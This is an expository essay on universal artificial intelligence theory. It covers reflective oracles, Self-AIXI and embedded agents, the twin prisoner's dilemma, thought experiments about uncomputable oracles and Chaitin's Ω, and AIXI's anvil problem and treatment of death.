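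The evil twin in Nachbar's proof also becomes harmless. If the matcher's best response is to let the oracle break a tie, the twin can do the same calculation and make the same query, but it gets an independent answer. It therefore can't predict the matcher's choice, even if it copies the matcher's probabilities and swaps heads with tails. If the matcher plays each side half the time, the twin wins only half the rounds.

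Foster and Young's theorem assumes that payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution. Programs can compute only countably many payoffs, so almost every such draw falls outside the games that the reflective class covers. But the payoffs in the earlier example, where the mismatcher was indifferent only if it gave heads a probability of 0.4995, are computable. The class therefore contains programs with those payoffs written into them, and the oracle's answers about these programs affect the mixture. Wyeth and colleagues note that the oracle can influence the mixture enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

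Excluding arbitrary real payoffs is a minor restriction by itself, since any payoff written to finitely many decimal places is computable. The dependence on exact ties is harder to accept. Foster and Young treat such ties as coincidences of probability zero, and here they occur only because the oracle's answers produce them.

### Computable only in the limit

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't give a way to find one. Leike and colleagues found a search procedure whose output converges to one. The procedure numbers all possible queries. At stage k, it considers tables that list a probability of yes for each of the first k queries, in multiples of 2^(−k). It tests a table by running the programs in those queries for k steps, using the table's own answers, and rejects the table if the results contradict it. It then tries to extend a surviving table to one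 more query with finer probabilities, and backtracks if no extension survives.

Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one chain of tables never fails. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search returns to any given stage only finitely often, and the answer to each query converges. With such an oracle, the Bayesian and Thompson-sampling strategies are limit-computable too.

Leike and colleagues suggest that practical methods could follow from this, but the construction itself is far from practical. At stage 10, there are already about 10³⁰ possible tables covering only ten queries. More fundamentally, the search gives no indication of when an answer has settled. A table that has passed a million stages may still fail at the next because a program in an early query halts. Stopping the search early leaves a computable strategy, which Putnam's opponent can defeat.

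### Peers with no oracle

The learner can represent a peer that has no oracle, because every computable strategy belongs to the reflective class, whichever reflective oracle the learner uses. The learner therefore comes to predict a computable agent that reasons very differently, though with some extra bits of prediction loss, as AIXI would. Peers that share the oracle can differ from the learner in their payoffs, patience and prior weights, and they need not be Bayesian.

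But a computable peer may be unable to represent the learner in return, because the learner's strategy need not be computable. In that case the theorem about mutual convergence doesn't apply, but a Thompson-sampling learner still approaches a best response to the peer. In matching pennies, it would learn to win nearly every round against a peer that follows a fixed deterministic program.

The reflective class may not contain the original AIXI, even though its learners are based on AIXI's design and can represent copies of themselves. If O is limit-computable, so are the probabilities of every strategy in the class, but exact AIXI may be one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

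### Peers with a different oracle

The theorems don't guarantee this when a peer uses another reflective oracle. Suppose two players play one round of the game that both win if their coins match. The first player's oracle selects the equilibrium in which both play heads, and the second player's selects the one in which both play tails. Each player is certain that the other's coin will match, but one plays heads and the other plays tails, so both lose. Over many rounds they might still settle on the same side, as two ordinary AIXIs might, but the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

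The peer's strategy may also be missing from the learner's class. A program that runs forever after every history never plays anything, and Wyeth and colleagues point out that for any way of dividing its missing probability between heads and tails, some reflective oracle divides it that way. One such oracle, O′, could give heads probability 1 in round n if the nth computer program halts, and probability 0 if it doesn't. A mismatcher with O′ can then play exactly like the halting player from the first section by asking O′ about the program that runs forever.

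No program with a limit-computable oracle O can decide which programs halt, by an argument from Leike and colleagues. Suppose a program with O could. It could then calculate O's answer about itself to within a third, without querying O, and do the opposite with certainty. But O's only consistent answer about a program that acts with certainty is a definite one, and this program would contradict it. So a matcher with O cannot represent the mismatcher with O′, even though O and O′ satisfy the same definition. If the matcher ran the mismatcher's source code, it would get different coins from the mismatcher's.

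A learner can't hedge by giving some weight to every possible oracle. Every strategy belongs to the reflective class of some oracle, but each class is countable and there are uncountably many strategies. So there are uncountably many classes, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of them.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. A shared oracle does resemble a cultural convention such as driving on the same side of the road, which nobody could deduce from the laws of motion, but it settles infinitely many choices instead of one, including what to assume about every program that never halts. Players could share a limit-computable oracle by agreeing on one search procedure and one numbering of the queries. Strangers have had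 no chance to agree on these, and a learner needs the guarantee most when its peers are strangers.

### Players outside every such class

Some players remain outside the class even with a shared oracle. The contrary strategy that opposes program t in round t belongs to the class because the oracle answers at random when there is a tie. A player that follows the same rule but always plays heads at an exact tie is deterministic. If it belonged to the class, it would be program k for some k, and in round k it would have to play the opposite of its own move. So it is outside the class, and the only ability it needs beyond those of the contrary strategy is recognising an exact tie. The same argument applies to the reflective class of any other oracle.

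Against such players, the learner keeps the guarantees that don't require a true hypothesis in the class. Kusum adds another, called calibration, which holds for every possible sequence, however the peer chooses its moves. Suppose the learner often gives a probability between 60% and 70% to a peer cooperating, and keeps doing so. The share of those rounds in which the peer cooperates must then end up within that range or arbitrarily close to it. The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range.

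The proof again relies on hypotheses built from the learner's own forecasts. Suppose the learner keeps forecasting 65% and the peer cooperates in 80% of those rounds. A hypothesis that uses the learner's forecasts but replaces 65% with 80% would outscore the learner by an average of about 0.078 bits in each of those rounds. If this hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, dominance limits its total gain to 100 bits, so the error can persist for only about 1,300 of those rounds.

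Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. If a peer with a different oracle plays heads in half of all rounds, in an order the learner can't represent, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated. The learner would then win only half its games of matching pennies, while a player that shared the peer's oracle might win nearly all.

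## Predicting others by simulation and by likeness to oneself

A reflective oracle lets learners predict one another, but this doesn't explain how a learner could use its resemblance to a peer. To predict a peer, a learner can run the peer's program, find a pattern that fits the peer's behaviour, or ask what it would do in the peer's place. AIXI's mixture covers the first two methods, but AIXI can't reason from its own case because it has no model of itself. Since 2023, researchers have designed universal agents that do model themselves, and some of these treat their own choices as evidence about what similar peers will do.

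### Running the peer's program

Simulation works well as long as the peer isn't simulating the learner. If two programs play matching pennies by running each other's source code, neither ever chooses a move, because each simulation starts another one.

A simulation that stops after a fixed number of levels produces an answer, but the answer depends on the number. Suppose the innermost matcher plays heads without thinking. A mismatcher that simulates it plays tails, and a matcher that simulates that mismatcher also plays tails. The next mismatcher and the next matcher both play heads, and the pattern repeats every four levels. Each player wants to be exactly one level deeper than its opponent, but they can't both be.

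In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) point out that extra levels of this kind of reasoning add computation but no new observations. The added computation can help a learner whose predictions are imperfect, but not an ideal Bayesian.

### Fitting behaviour without the program

A mixture over programs can predict a peer without containing the peer's program. It only needs a program that gives the right probabilities for the peer's moves in the history that actually occurs. Suppose a peer has a million-bit program, deliberates for a billion steps every round, and always cooperates. The hypothesis "always cooperates" takes only a few bits and predicts this peer perfectly.

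The short hypothesis doesn't capture how the peer would respond to new situations. If the payoffs change, the deliberating peer may defect, while the short hypothesis still predicts cooperation. The mixture then has to learn more about the peer and makes errors that a full simulation would have avoided.

Two agents that predict each other in this way avoid an endless chain of simulations because neither has to run the other. Meulemans and colleagues propose a device called the reflective universal inductor as an alternative to a reflective oracle. It supplies the predictions of a universal mixture whose hypotheses are programs that may consult the inductor. There are limits on how often these programs can consult it, and exact planning can require infinitely many consultations, so agents that use the inductor plan approximately. They can look further ahead and reduce their errors over time.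 Meulemans and colleagues compare the inductor to a neural network trained on records of agents predicting one another, which returns a prediction without running nested simulations.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses an action by searching through all its possible plans. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future behaviour instead. It has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over the policies it might be running. For each action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

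Suppose that Self-AIXI can stay where it is for a reward of 0.6, or go through a door to a lever that gives a reward of 1 if pulled and 0 otherwise. AIXI would immediately choose to go through the door and pull the lever. But if ζ gives only a 50% chance that Self-AIXI would pull the lever, going through the door has an expected reward of 0.5, so Self-AIXI stays. If it has seen itself pull such levers often enough, ζ predicts that it will pull this one, the expected reward rises towards 1, and it goes through. Self-AIXI's predictions about itself come to include each improvement in its choices, so looking one step ahead can gradually achieve what planning many steps ahead would. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

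The example also shows how Self-AIXI can get stuck. If it never goes through the door and nothing else teaches it that it pulls levers, it keeps underestimating itself. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain conditions, and conjectured that all reasonable hypothesis classes meet one of them. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture by adapting Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. For some choices of universal computer, Self-AIXI never comes to behave optimally, even if its hypothesis class contains the truth.

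*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also criticises the original assumptions and proposes making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. It would then sometimes go through the door and learn that it does pull the lever. With this change, its long-run performance comes within a small margin of optimal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) similarly notes that Self-AIXI must explore enough to learn about its surroundings.

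Self-AIXI's knowledge of itself doesn't help it predict peers, because it keeps separate mixtures over environments and over its own policies. Its percepts update only the first, and its actions update only the second. It could learn that it always cooperates without becoming any more confident that an identical peer will.

### One model of the agent and its surroundings

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two mixtures. Their embedded agents consider hypotheses called universes, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. The agent predicts with a mixture ρ over these universes:

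ρ(eₜ | history, aₜ) = Σ w(λ | history, aₜ) · λ(eₜ | history, aₜ)

Here λ is a universe and w is its current weight. The weight depends on aₜ, the action the agent is considering, because the agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it lives in. AIXI's weights, by contrast, change only when a percept arrives.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an early account of AIXI, already suggested treating the agent's actions as random variables and conditioning on them. The joint AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter studied does this, but its hypothesis class does not contain the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to obtain a class that contains both the agent and its peers.

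*From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits this work with letting a universal agent treat itself and other universal agents as part of its environment. That seems right as long as every agent uses the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their theory and call the shared oracle a form of "precomputed consistency" between the agents.

### How much likeness saves

Agents can be alike because they have a common origin, such as shared genes or the same base model. They can also arrive independently at the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure functional similarity by the information that an agent's policy π and its environment ν, which includes the peers, have in common. For a universe λ made up of π and ν, the degree of similarity is

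S = log₂ [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where w(π) is the total weight of all universes containing π, and w(ν) is the total weight of all universes containing ν. If the prior treats the two as independent, S is zero. With simplicity weights, S is roughly K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ), up to a constant. This is the number of bits saved by describing the agent and its environment together.

Suppose an agent and a peer each take 1,000 bits to describe and share 900 of those bits. Ignoring the rest of the environment, they take about 1,100 bits together instead of 2,000. Once the agent has learned its own policy, the peer adds about 100 bits, which limits the further total squared error to about 69. An unrelated peer would add 1,000 bits, and the limit would be 693. AIXI has no model of itself to build on, so it needs the full 1,000 bits for the similar peer too.

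But the embedded agent first has to learn its own policy, which can take up to 1,000 bits. AIXI skips this step because it never predicts its own actions. AIXI also benefits from similarities among its peers. If it meets ten peers that all share the same 900 bits, it needs 1,000 bits to learn the first and about 100 for each of the others, or about 1,900 in total. The embedded agent needs 1,000 for itself and 100 for each peer, or 2,000 in total. Learning its own policy therefore helps the embedded agent most when it has already learned that policy well and meets its first similar peer.

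AIXI can also notice some ways in which a peer resembles it, because its hypotheses can use its past actions as data. One short hypothesis is that the peer does whatever AIXI did the last time AIXI was in this situation. This particular hypothesis can't help in a situation that AIXI has never faced, whereas an embedded agent can base its prediction on what it is about to do itself.

These savings are differences between upper limits on error, so the actual errors may differ by less. Meulemans and colleagues give examples where the similarity is very large but a joint model and two separate models make identical predictions. They also prove that the joint model's average prediction loss is never higher than that of the separate models. This average is over universes drawn from the joint model's own prior, which favours that model.

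A universal agent with a simplicity prior has to believe in some likeness. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior never treats policies and environments as independent, whichever universal computer is used to measure description lengths. The average of S over the prior is the mutual information between policy and environment, so this average is always positive. For some pairs of policy and environment, S is arbitrarily large.

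The proof builds a policy and an environment around the same complicated subroutine. A program for both needs to contain the subroutine only once, so it is barely longer than a program for either of them. The pairs in the proof are contrived, but a second theorem covers many other ways of sharing a subroutine, provided the subroutine can be recovered from the behaviour of the whole. Both theorems concern an agent's expectations before it has seen anything, and the amount of similarity still depends on the choice of universal computer, so neither theorem implies that any two real agents are alike.

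### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent's belief that another agent is like itself can change its actions as well as its predictions. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. In the payoffs Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

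Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and d the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. The expected value of cooperating is 2c, and that of defecting is 3d + (1 − d) = 1 + 2d. The embedded agent therefore cooperates if c − d is more than 1/2. If the agent is certain that the other player is its twin, c is 1 and d is 0, so it cooperates and gets 2 instead of 1.

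Much earlier work on this kind of cooperation assumed that agents could read each other's source code. Meulemans and colleagues also consider two copies that must learn they are alike by playing repeatedly. For simplicity, each agent cares only about the current round. It starts with a probability α that the other player is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own. Then c − d equals the agent's current probability that the other player is a copy, so it cooperates once that probability exceeds 1/2.

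Suppose α is 10%, so both agents begin by defecting. Every round of mutual defection is evidence that they are copies, because two independent policies would make the same choices only by chance. Suppose also that a random policy from the pool, playing against a defector, defects in all of the first k rounds with probability p = 0.05 + 0.95 × 2^(−k). After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds in favour of a copy are α : (1 − α)p. The probability of a copy is about 40% after three rounds and 50.4% after four, so both agents cooperate from round 5 onwards.

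If two identical agents shared a prior that gave likeness a weight α of only 4%, the probability they assign to facing a copy would never rise above about 45%, and both would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because two identical agents take about half as many bits to describe as two different ones.

Neither agent simulates the other. Their class doesn't need to contain a Bayesian planner, because "defect four times, then cooperate" already describes how each agent behaves.

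### Subjective embedded equilibrium

This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, since in any single round either player would gain by defecting while the other cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues call it a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own joint model, with its own action counted as evidence.
- Each agent's model gives the right probabilities for what actually happens.

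They prove that embedded agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games where every agent sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs. Each agent's mixture must dominate the true universe and give every possible history a nonzero probability.

Like Kalai and Lehrer's players, the agents can be wrong about actions they never take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents also have to learn what their rewards are, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, so the concept excludes almost nothing.

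Their stricter concept, embedded equilibrium, adds a shared rule for what one agent's deviation implies about the others. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the rule is that twins always deviate together. If the rule is instead that everyone else's policy stays the same, the concept reduces to Nash equilibrium, and only mutual defection qualifies.

### When the peer is not alike

If an agent hedges its assumption that a peer is like itself, being wrong raises the bound on its prediction errors only slightly. Suppose the agent gives half its prior weight to hypotheses in which the peer is like itself and half to hypotheses in which the peer is unrelated. For an unrelated peer of 1,000 bits, halving the weight adds one bit, so the bound rises from 693 errors to about 694. For the similar peer in the earlier example, the agent still saves nearly 900 bits.

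An agent can lose much more by acting on likeness. Against a stranger who always defects, the agent with an α of 10% would see the same first four rounds, reach the same 50.4%, and cooperate in round 5, getting 0 instead of 1. Mutual defection is weak evidence of a common program, since most agents have a reason to defect.

A single difference in behaviour corrects this mistake by ruling out an exact copy, so the agent goes back to defecting in round 6. A vaguer belief in likeness lasts longer. Suppose an agent believes that the peer either matches its choice 90% of the time or always defects, and gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of matching. Each time the agent cooperates and the peer defects, the odds fall by a factor of 10. After three such rounds they are even, c is 45% and d is 5%, and the agent stops cooperating.

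Three lost points may not matter much, but the stakes can vary between rounds. A peer could match the agent's choices for a thousand low-stakes rounds and then defect in one worth more than all of them together. The agent couldn't foresee this from the earlier rounds, just as a long run of alternating coins can't rule out a switch at round 1,000,000.

### Evidence and influence

The case for cooperating with a twin depends on treating one's own choice as evidence about the twin's. Evidential decision theory does this by rating each action by the outcome the agent would expect on learning it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of the action. Neither twin's choice affects the other's, so a causal reasoner assigns the same probability x to the other cooperating, whichever action it considers. Cooperating is then worth 2x and defecting is worth 1 + 2x, so defecting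 is better by 1 whatever x is.

An evidential reasoner can reply that twins who accept this argument get 1 each, while twins who reject it get 2 each. A causal reasoner can agree and still maintain that each twin individually would have gained by defecting. Both may be equally confident that the twins will act alike, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues favour evidential reasoning. They say that causal reasoning is correct for an agent outside the system it is modelling, because its actions really are interventions on that system. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe, and they argue that the agent predicts less well if it ignores what its deliberation reveals about similar agents. They also favour evidential reasoning for practical reasons, because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current AI models estimate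 conditional probabilities, not the effects of interventions.

However, evidential reasoning can lead to very bad decisions. Suppose an agent has noticed that agents who buy smoke alarms tend to live in houses that catch fire. It might treat buying an alarm as evidence that its own house will catch fire, and so not buy one, even though the alarm would make it safer. Meulemans and colleagues recognise a similar danger in their own theory. An embedded agent may treat any departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards, and so never depart from that policy. They think this could make the problem of dogmatic priors worse than it is for AIXI.

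The two kinds of reasoning can still lead to the same behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents without self-models that consider the hypothesis that their opponent's move copies their own. If these agents give this hypothesis the same prior weight α, they can also come to cooperate, because each falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues think a large α is harder to justify for these agents than for identical ones. But a rule that copies a move is very short, so AIXI's prior might give it considerable weight. Self-AIXI is also hard to classify. Wyeth and colleagues note that one way of defining the value of its actions would make it "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist".

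Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recommends cooperating with a twin for another reason. The agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a decision procedure that both twins run. To do this, it has to consider what would follow if a deterministic program gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of that. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem because their agent is uncertain which policy it is running, so defecting is one of the things it might actually do.

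This solution is fragile when the agent knows itself well. Suppose that after a long run of cooperation, the agent's model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a random slip that would make the agent alone defect in the next round, and 1 in 100,000 to the twins' shared policy being to defect in that round. If the agent did defect, the cause would almost certainly be a slip, and the twin would still cooperate. So c and d are both close to 1, and defecting is worth almost 3 while cooperating is worth about 2. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' example don't have this problem, because they consider only deterministic policies, which never slip.

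## Thought experiments about oracles, testimony and the fate of others

An agent that models itself can use that knowledge to understand peers that resemble it. The knowledge helps much less when strangers offer the agent a device that they say no program can imitate.

### The alien halting oracle

In a mailing-list post titled *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) imagines that aliens contact Earth and announce that some laws of physics are not computable. They offer to sell sealed black boxes that they claim solve the halting problem. Once an hour, the owner can submit a program, and the box reports whether the program will halt or run forever. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes, so many people want to buy one. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud reasons with Solomonoff's prior. It forbids the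 sale because it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

Dai argues that people would instead give the aliens' claim a little credence at first, and more as the box passed more tests. No hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture describes a true halting oracle, so no number of tests can make the claim credible.

The zero is correct in one sense. No program can produce all of the box's answers, and the probability ξ gives to the first N answers all being correct tends to zero as N grows. But it doesn't follow that ξ would put the box's record down to luck. Suppose the scientists submit the first 1,024 programs in numerical order, which takes about six weeks. Anyone who knows how many of those programs halt can work out which ones they are:

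1. Run all 1,024 programs in parallel.
2. Wait until the known number of them have halted.
3. Conclude that the others will run forever.

The number that halt is between 0 and 1,024, so it takes about 10 bits to write down. If the instructions take another 200 bits, a 210-bit program prints every correct answer. By dominance, ξ assigns the 1,024 correct answers a probability of at least about 2^(−210), whereas coin flips would get them all right with probability 2^(−1,024). A predictor that follows ξ makes at most about 210 wrong guesses about the first 1,024 answers, and at most about 220 about the first million.

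The fraud-prevention AI should therefore come to expect correct answers. It would attribute them to an impostor, such as a box that runs each program for an enormous but fixed number of steps and answers "forever" if the program hasn't halted by then. No finite series of tests can distinguish every such impostor from a true oracle, but a buyer with a hundred questions doesn't need to tell them apart.

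The same calculation applies to the mismatcher who plays heads in round n if the nth program halts. AIXI's class doesn't contain him, but a matcher that follows ξ's forecasts would lose to him only about 220 times in a million rounds.

### Richer priors

One response to Dai's story is to let the hypotheses use halting oracles. Dai replies that the problem recurs, because a prior based on any kind of computer gives zero weight to a more powerful kind, such as one that solves the halting problem for the first kind.

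He had earlier proposed skipping all these levels by measuring simplicity in the language of set theory. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the weight of the object it describes. In a language with 32 symbols, a description 20 symbols long adds 32^(−20), or 2^(−100). Set theory can easily define which programs halt, so the aliens' box gets some weight. But this prior still gives zero weight to a device that can decide whether any given statement of set theory is true.

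In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai bases the general argument on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own statements. If it could, it could also express a statement equivalent to "this statement is not true", which would be true exactly when it was false. A device that recognises the language's truths therefore can't be described in that language, so a prior over the language's descriptions gives it no weight. A richer language can describe that device, but not one that recognises the richer language's own truths.

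Eliezer Yudkowsky first objected that such a device is inconceivable, because someone could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question. Dai replied that the device only has to judge statements in one fixed logic, and that the universe containing it could be too rich for that logic to describe, so the question would never arise.

Dai wants a method of induction that gives some weight, for every formal language, to a device that decides which of its sentences are true, or else a good reason to give such devices no weight. Yudkowsky answered that the phrase "every formal language" raises the same problem, because for any set of languages it might refer to, the truth predicate for all of them together is not in any of them. Dai accepted that Tarski's result may affect more than attempts to generalise Solomonoff induction.

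Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gives a second argument, which does not rely on formal truth. For any probability distribution over whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which it gives less than some extremely small probability. That phrase is a short description of the number, so a prior that favours simplicity should give the number much more probability. One objection is that the description must also specify the distribution, which could make it very long. Another is that no program can use the description if the distribution is uncomputable. Dai replies to the second objection that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds the number and shows it to us.

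These arguments are convincing against a prior that leaves nothing out, but weaker as a defence of human judgement. People have no general method for weighing such claims either. As with the halting oracle, any finite record of tests of the richer device could also have been produced by a computable one.

### Computable reasoning about uncomputable things

Yudkowsky's main reply in the 2009 discussion is that Solomonoff induction is designed to do about as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and doesn't assume that the universe is computable. If a person's reasoning about uncomputable things is itself computable, the mixture already includes it. Others go further and argue that the learner should come to believe in the box whenever the person does, because the learner's mixture contains the person's algorithm.

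The stronger version rests on a confusion between two ways of using a model of a person. One program in the mixture might predict what the person will say, such as "this box is a halting oracle", and it could have a lot of weight in ξ even if the person were wrong. Another might predict the box's behaviour by copying the person's forecasts. Yudkowsky's reply depends on the second program, and the log-loss bound applies to that one.

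A full description of a person may take billions of bits, in which case the bound is worth little. But the useful part of the person's reasoning may be short. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives an example of a computable strategy for predicting when programs will halt:

- If the aliens say that a program runs forever, expect it never to halt.
- If they say that it halts, give it a small probability of halting at each step.
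- Keep some weight on another method in case the aliens are wrong.

This strategy treats the aliens like the neighbour who announces the weather. The ideal learner doesn't need the strategy here, because one of its hypotheses can predict any run of a program by carrying out the same steps. It would be more useful to a learner with limited computing power.

ξ can match someone's forecasts without sharing their beliefs. Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, provides an example. A program that searches for a counterexample halts only if the conjecture is false. If the box outputs that this program runs forever, someone who trusts the box will believe the conjecture. ξ can become confident that nobody will ever observe a counterexample, but it has no separate probability for the conjecture being true. The difference would matter only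 if there were a counterexample that nobody ever found.

Dai agreed that a computable person couldn't beat Solomonoff's distribution at prediction. He then asked about a person who uses uncomputable physics to think, for example by consulting the box. If AIXI also sees the box's answers, it can learn any short computable rule for using them. The person keeps a clear advantage only if AIXI can't see the answers.

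Dai also suggested that a person can act on a probability that nobody can compute. His examples use the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the longest time that any halting machine with n states runs, and it grows faster than any computable function. Suppose someone believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and that guessing this correctly pays BB(101). They can tell that the bet is good without knowing either number.

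Yudkowsky asked for a natural case in which this kind of reasoning wins without an adversary. Dai proposed a game in which the player sees BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero, and so on. In each round, betting on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever happens, and betting on 0 pays 1 if a zero appears. A person who understands the sequence soon bets only on 1, because the runs of ones become so long that the small payments add up to more than 1 before the next zero.

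An agent that uses Solomonoff's distribution can go wrong in rounds whose numbers are easy to describe, such as the one at twice the length of the last run. It assigns a probability above 2^(−100) to a zero in that round, so it bets on 0 and loses the sure payment. This happens in every later run, so its total losses grow without limit. The mistakes become extremely rare, and Dai anticipated this objection by offering a sequence that grows more slowly. But each mistaken bet still loses only 2^(−100). The game shows that good forecasts can lead to worse decisions even without an adversary, but the loss is very small over any period of play a person could observe.

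### A thousand digits of Ω

In an online discussion of Dai's puzzle, one commenter replaced the box with a sheet of paper. The aliens hand over a thousand binary digits and say these are the first thousand digits of Chaitin's Ω, which they found with a halting oracle.

Ω, the earlier example of a lower semicomputable quantity, is the probability that a random program halts. Its digits encode the answers to halting problems very compactly. Suppose the only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, which coin flips produce with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If 0 and 110 halt and the other two run forever, Ω is 5/8, or 0.101 in binary. Someone who knows Ω can run all four programs in parallel until the probabilities of those that have halted add up to 5/8. The other two can't halt after that, because the total would then exceed Ω.

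In the same way, the first thousand digits of the real Ω determine which programs of up to a thousand bits halt. No program much shorter than a thousand bits can print those digits, so most of them look like coin flips to a learner that hasn't seen the sheet.

In the commenter's story, people quickly verify the first few digits, then a few more over the following generations. They become more confident in the sheet with each success, but the commenter claims that Solomonoff induction gives the next digit a 50% chance of being correct however many have already matched.

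That would be right if the learner had never seen the sheet. But once it has, the digits are part of its history, and "each verified digit copies the sheet" is a short rule. Suppose the rule takes 20 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that verified digits are coin flips. Each match doubles the odds in favour of the rule, so the odds are even after 20 matches and 1,024 to 1 after 30. If these are the only two hypotheses, the learner then assigns a probability of about 99.95% to the next digit matching. The rule is computable even though the digits on the sheet are not, so the selected-bits theorem applies here too.

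The rest of the objection concerns the digits that nobody will ever verify. Gregory Chaitin proved that a system of axioms can settle only finitely many digits of Ω, at most a constant more than the number of bits needed to describe the axioms. Suppose mathematicians can verify only 50 digits. Then "the sheet is correct throughout" and "the sheet is correct only for the 50 digits that anyone will check" predict the same results. A person can believe the first and reject the second, but ξ only forecasts what the learner will observe.

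One participant replied to the commenter that Solomonoff induction should work this way, since it has beliefs only about future observations, not the external universe. Another answered that a program in the mixture can reason internally about infinite objects, including halting oracles, and gain weight if this leads to good forecasts. Both can be right, because AIXI may rely on a program that treats the sheet as a list of Ω's digits, but that program gains weight only through its predictions. Because AIXI's rewards arrive as percepts, a wrong belief about digits that never affect its percepts can't reduce its reward. An agent that cares about facts it will never observe could reasonably want more than good predictions of its percepts.

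### The anvil problem

Suppose AIXI controls a robot and sees an anvil crush another robot of the same make. AIXI would benefit from concluding that an anvil could also crush its own robot and end its experience. The anvil problem is the worry that AIXI can't properly draw this conclusion, and might drop an anvil on its own robot to see what happens. Fox acknowledges in *Anvil Problem* that one could see the self-model AIXI lacks as a detail that any abstraction has to leave out, but considers a correct account of self-modification essential for future AI.

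AIXI can predict what its camera would show, as in the earlier case of the robot and the cliff, but it has difficulty with what comes afterwards. Suppose a program simulates the physics of the room and computes AIXI's percepts from the signals in the robot's camera and reward wire. When the anvil falls, the simulation keeps running. The program outputs a dark image and whatever signal the broken wire carries, then takes AIXI's next action as input, as if the machine that chooses it were still intact.

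What AIXI does therefore depends on the reading the program assigns to the broken wire. If the reading is 0, AIXI expects no more reward and stays away from the anvil. If it is 1, AIXI has a reason to fetch the anvil. Watching the other robot may not show AIXI which reading is correct, because AIXI sees the wreckage but not the other robot's percepts. A person would say that the other robot no longer has any percepts, because the machine that received them is gone. AIXI can't apply this reasoning to itself, because every hypothesis places AIXI's policy outside the room.

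Connecting the agent's output to its own code doesn't solve the problem by itself. *failures of an embodied aixi* considers this for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, and points out that the result is no longer AIXItl. One commenter replied that it would still be AIXItl for the first step, but would then probably replace itself with something useless because it has no good model of self-modification. The commenter added that any agent without detailed initial knowledge of its environment would have this problem.

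A more radical approach puts the whole agent inside the environment. In their work on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter describe a model by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is just bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. An anvil could overwrite those bits like any others. But the model assumes so little about the agent that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

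### Missing probability as death

AIXI's hypotheses do include one kind of ending. They are semimeasures, so the probabilities they assign to the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. If no percept arrives, AIXI can't act again, because it only chooses its next action after a percept. They prove that a reward-maximising agent values this kind of death exactly as it would a permanent state with a reward of 0.

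The agent's attitude to death then depends on the scale of its rewards. Consider an example adapted from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A safe action pays 0.5 per step. A risky action pays 1, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the agent dies before receiving the reward. The reward at step t counts for 2^(−t) of its face value, so a steady reward of 1 is worth 1 in total. The agent takes the same action at every step:

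| | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, death worth 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rewards lowered by 1, death worth 0 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Rewards lowered by 1, death worth −1 per step | −0.50 | −0.67 |

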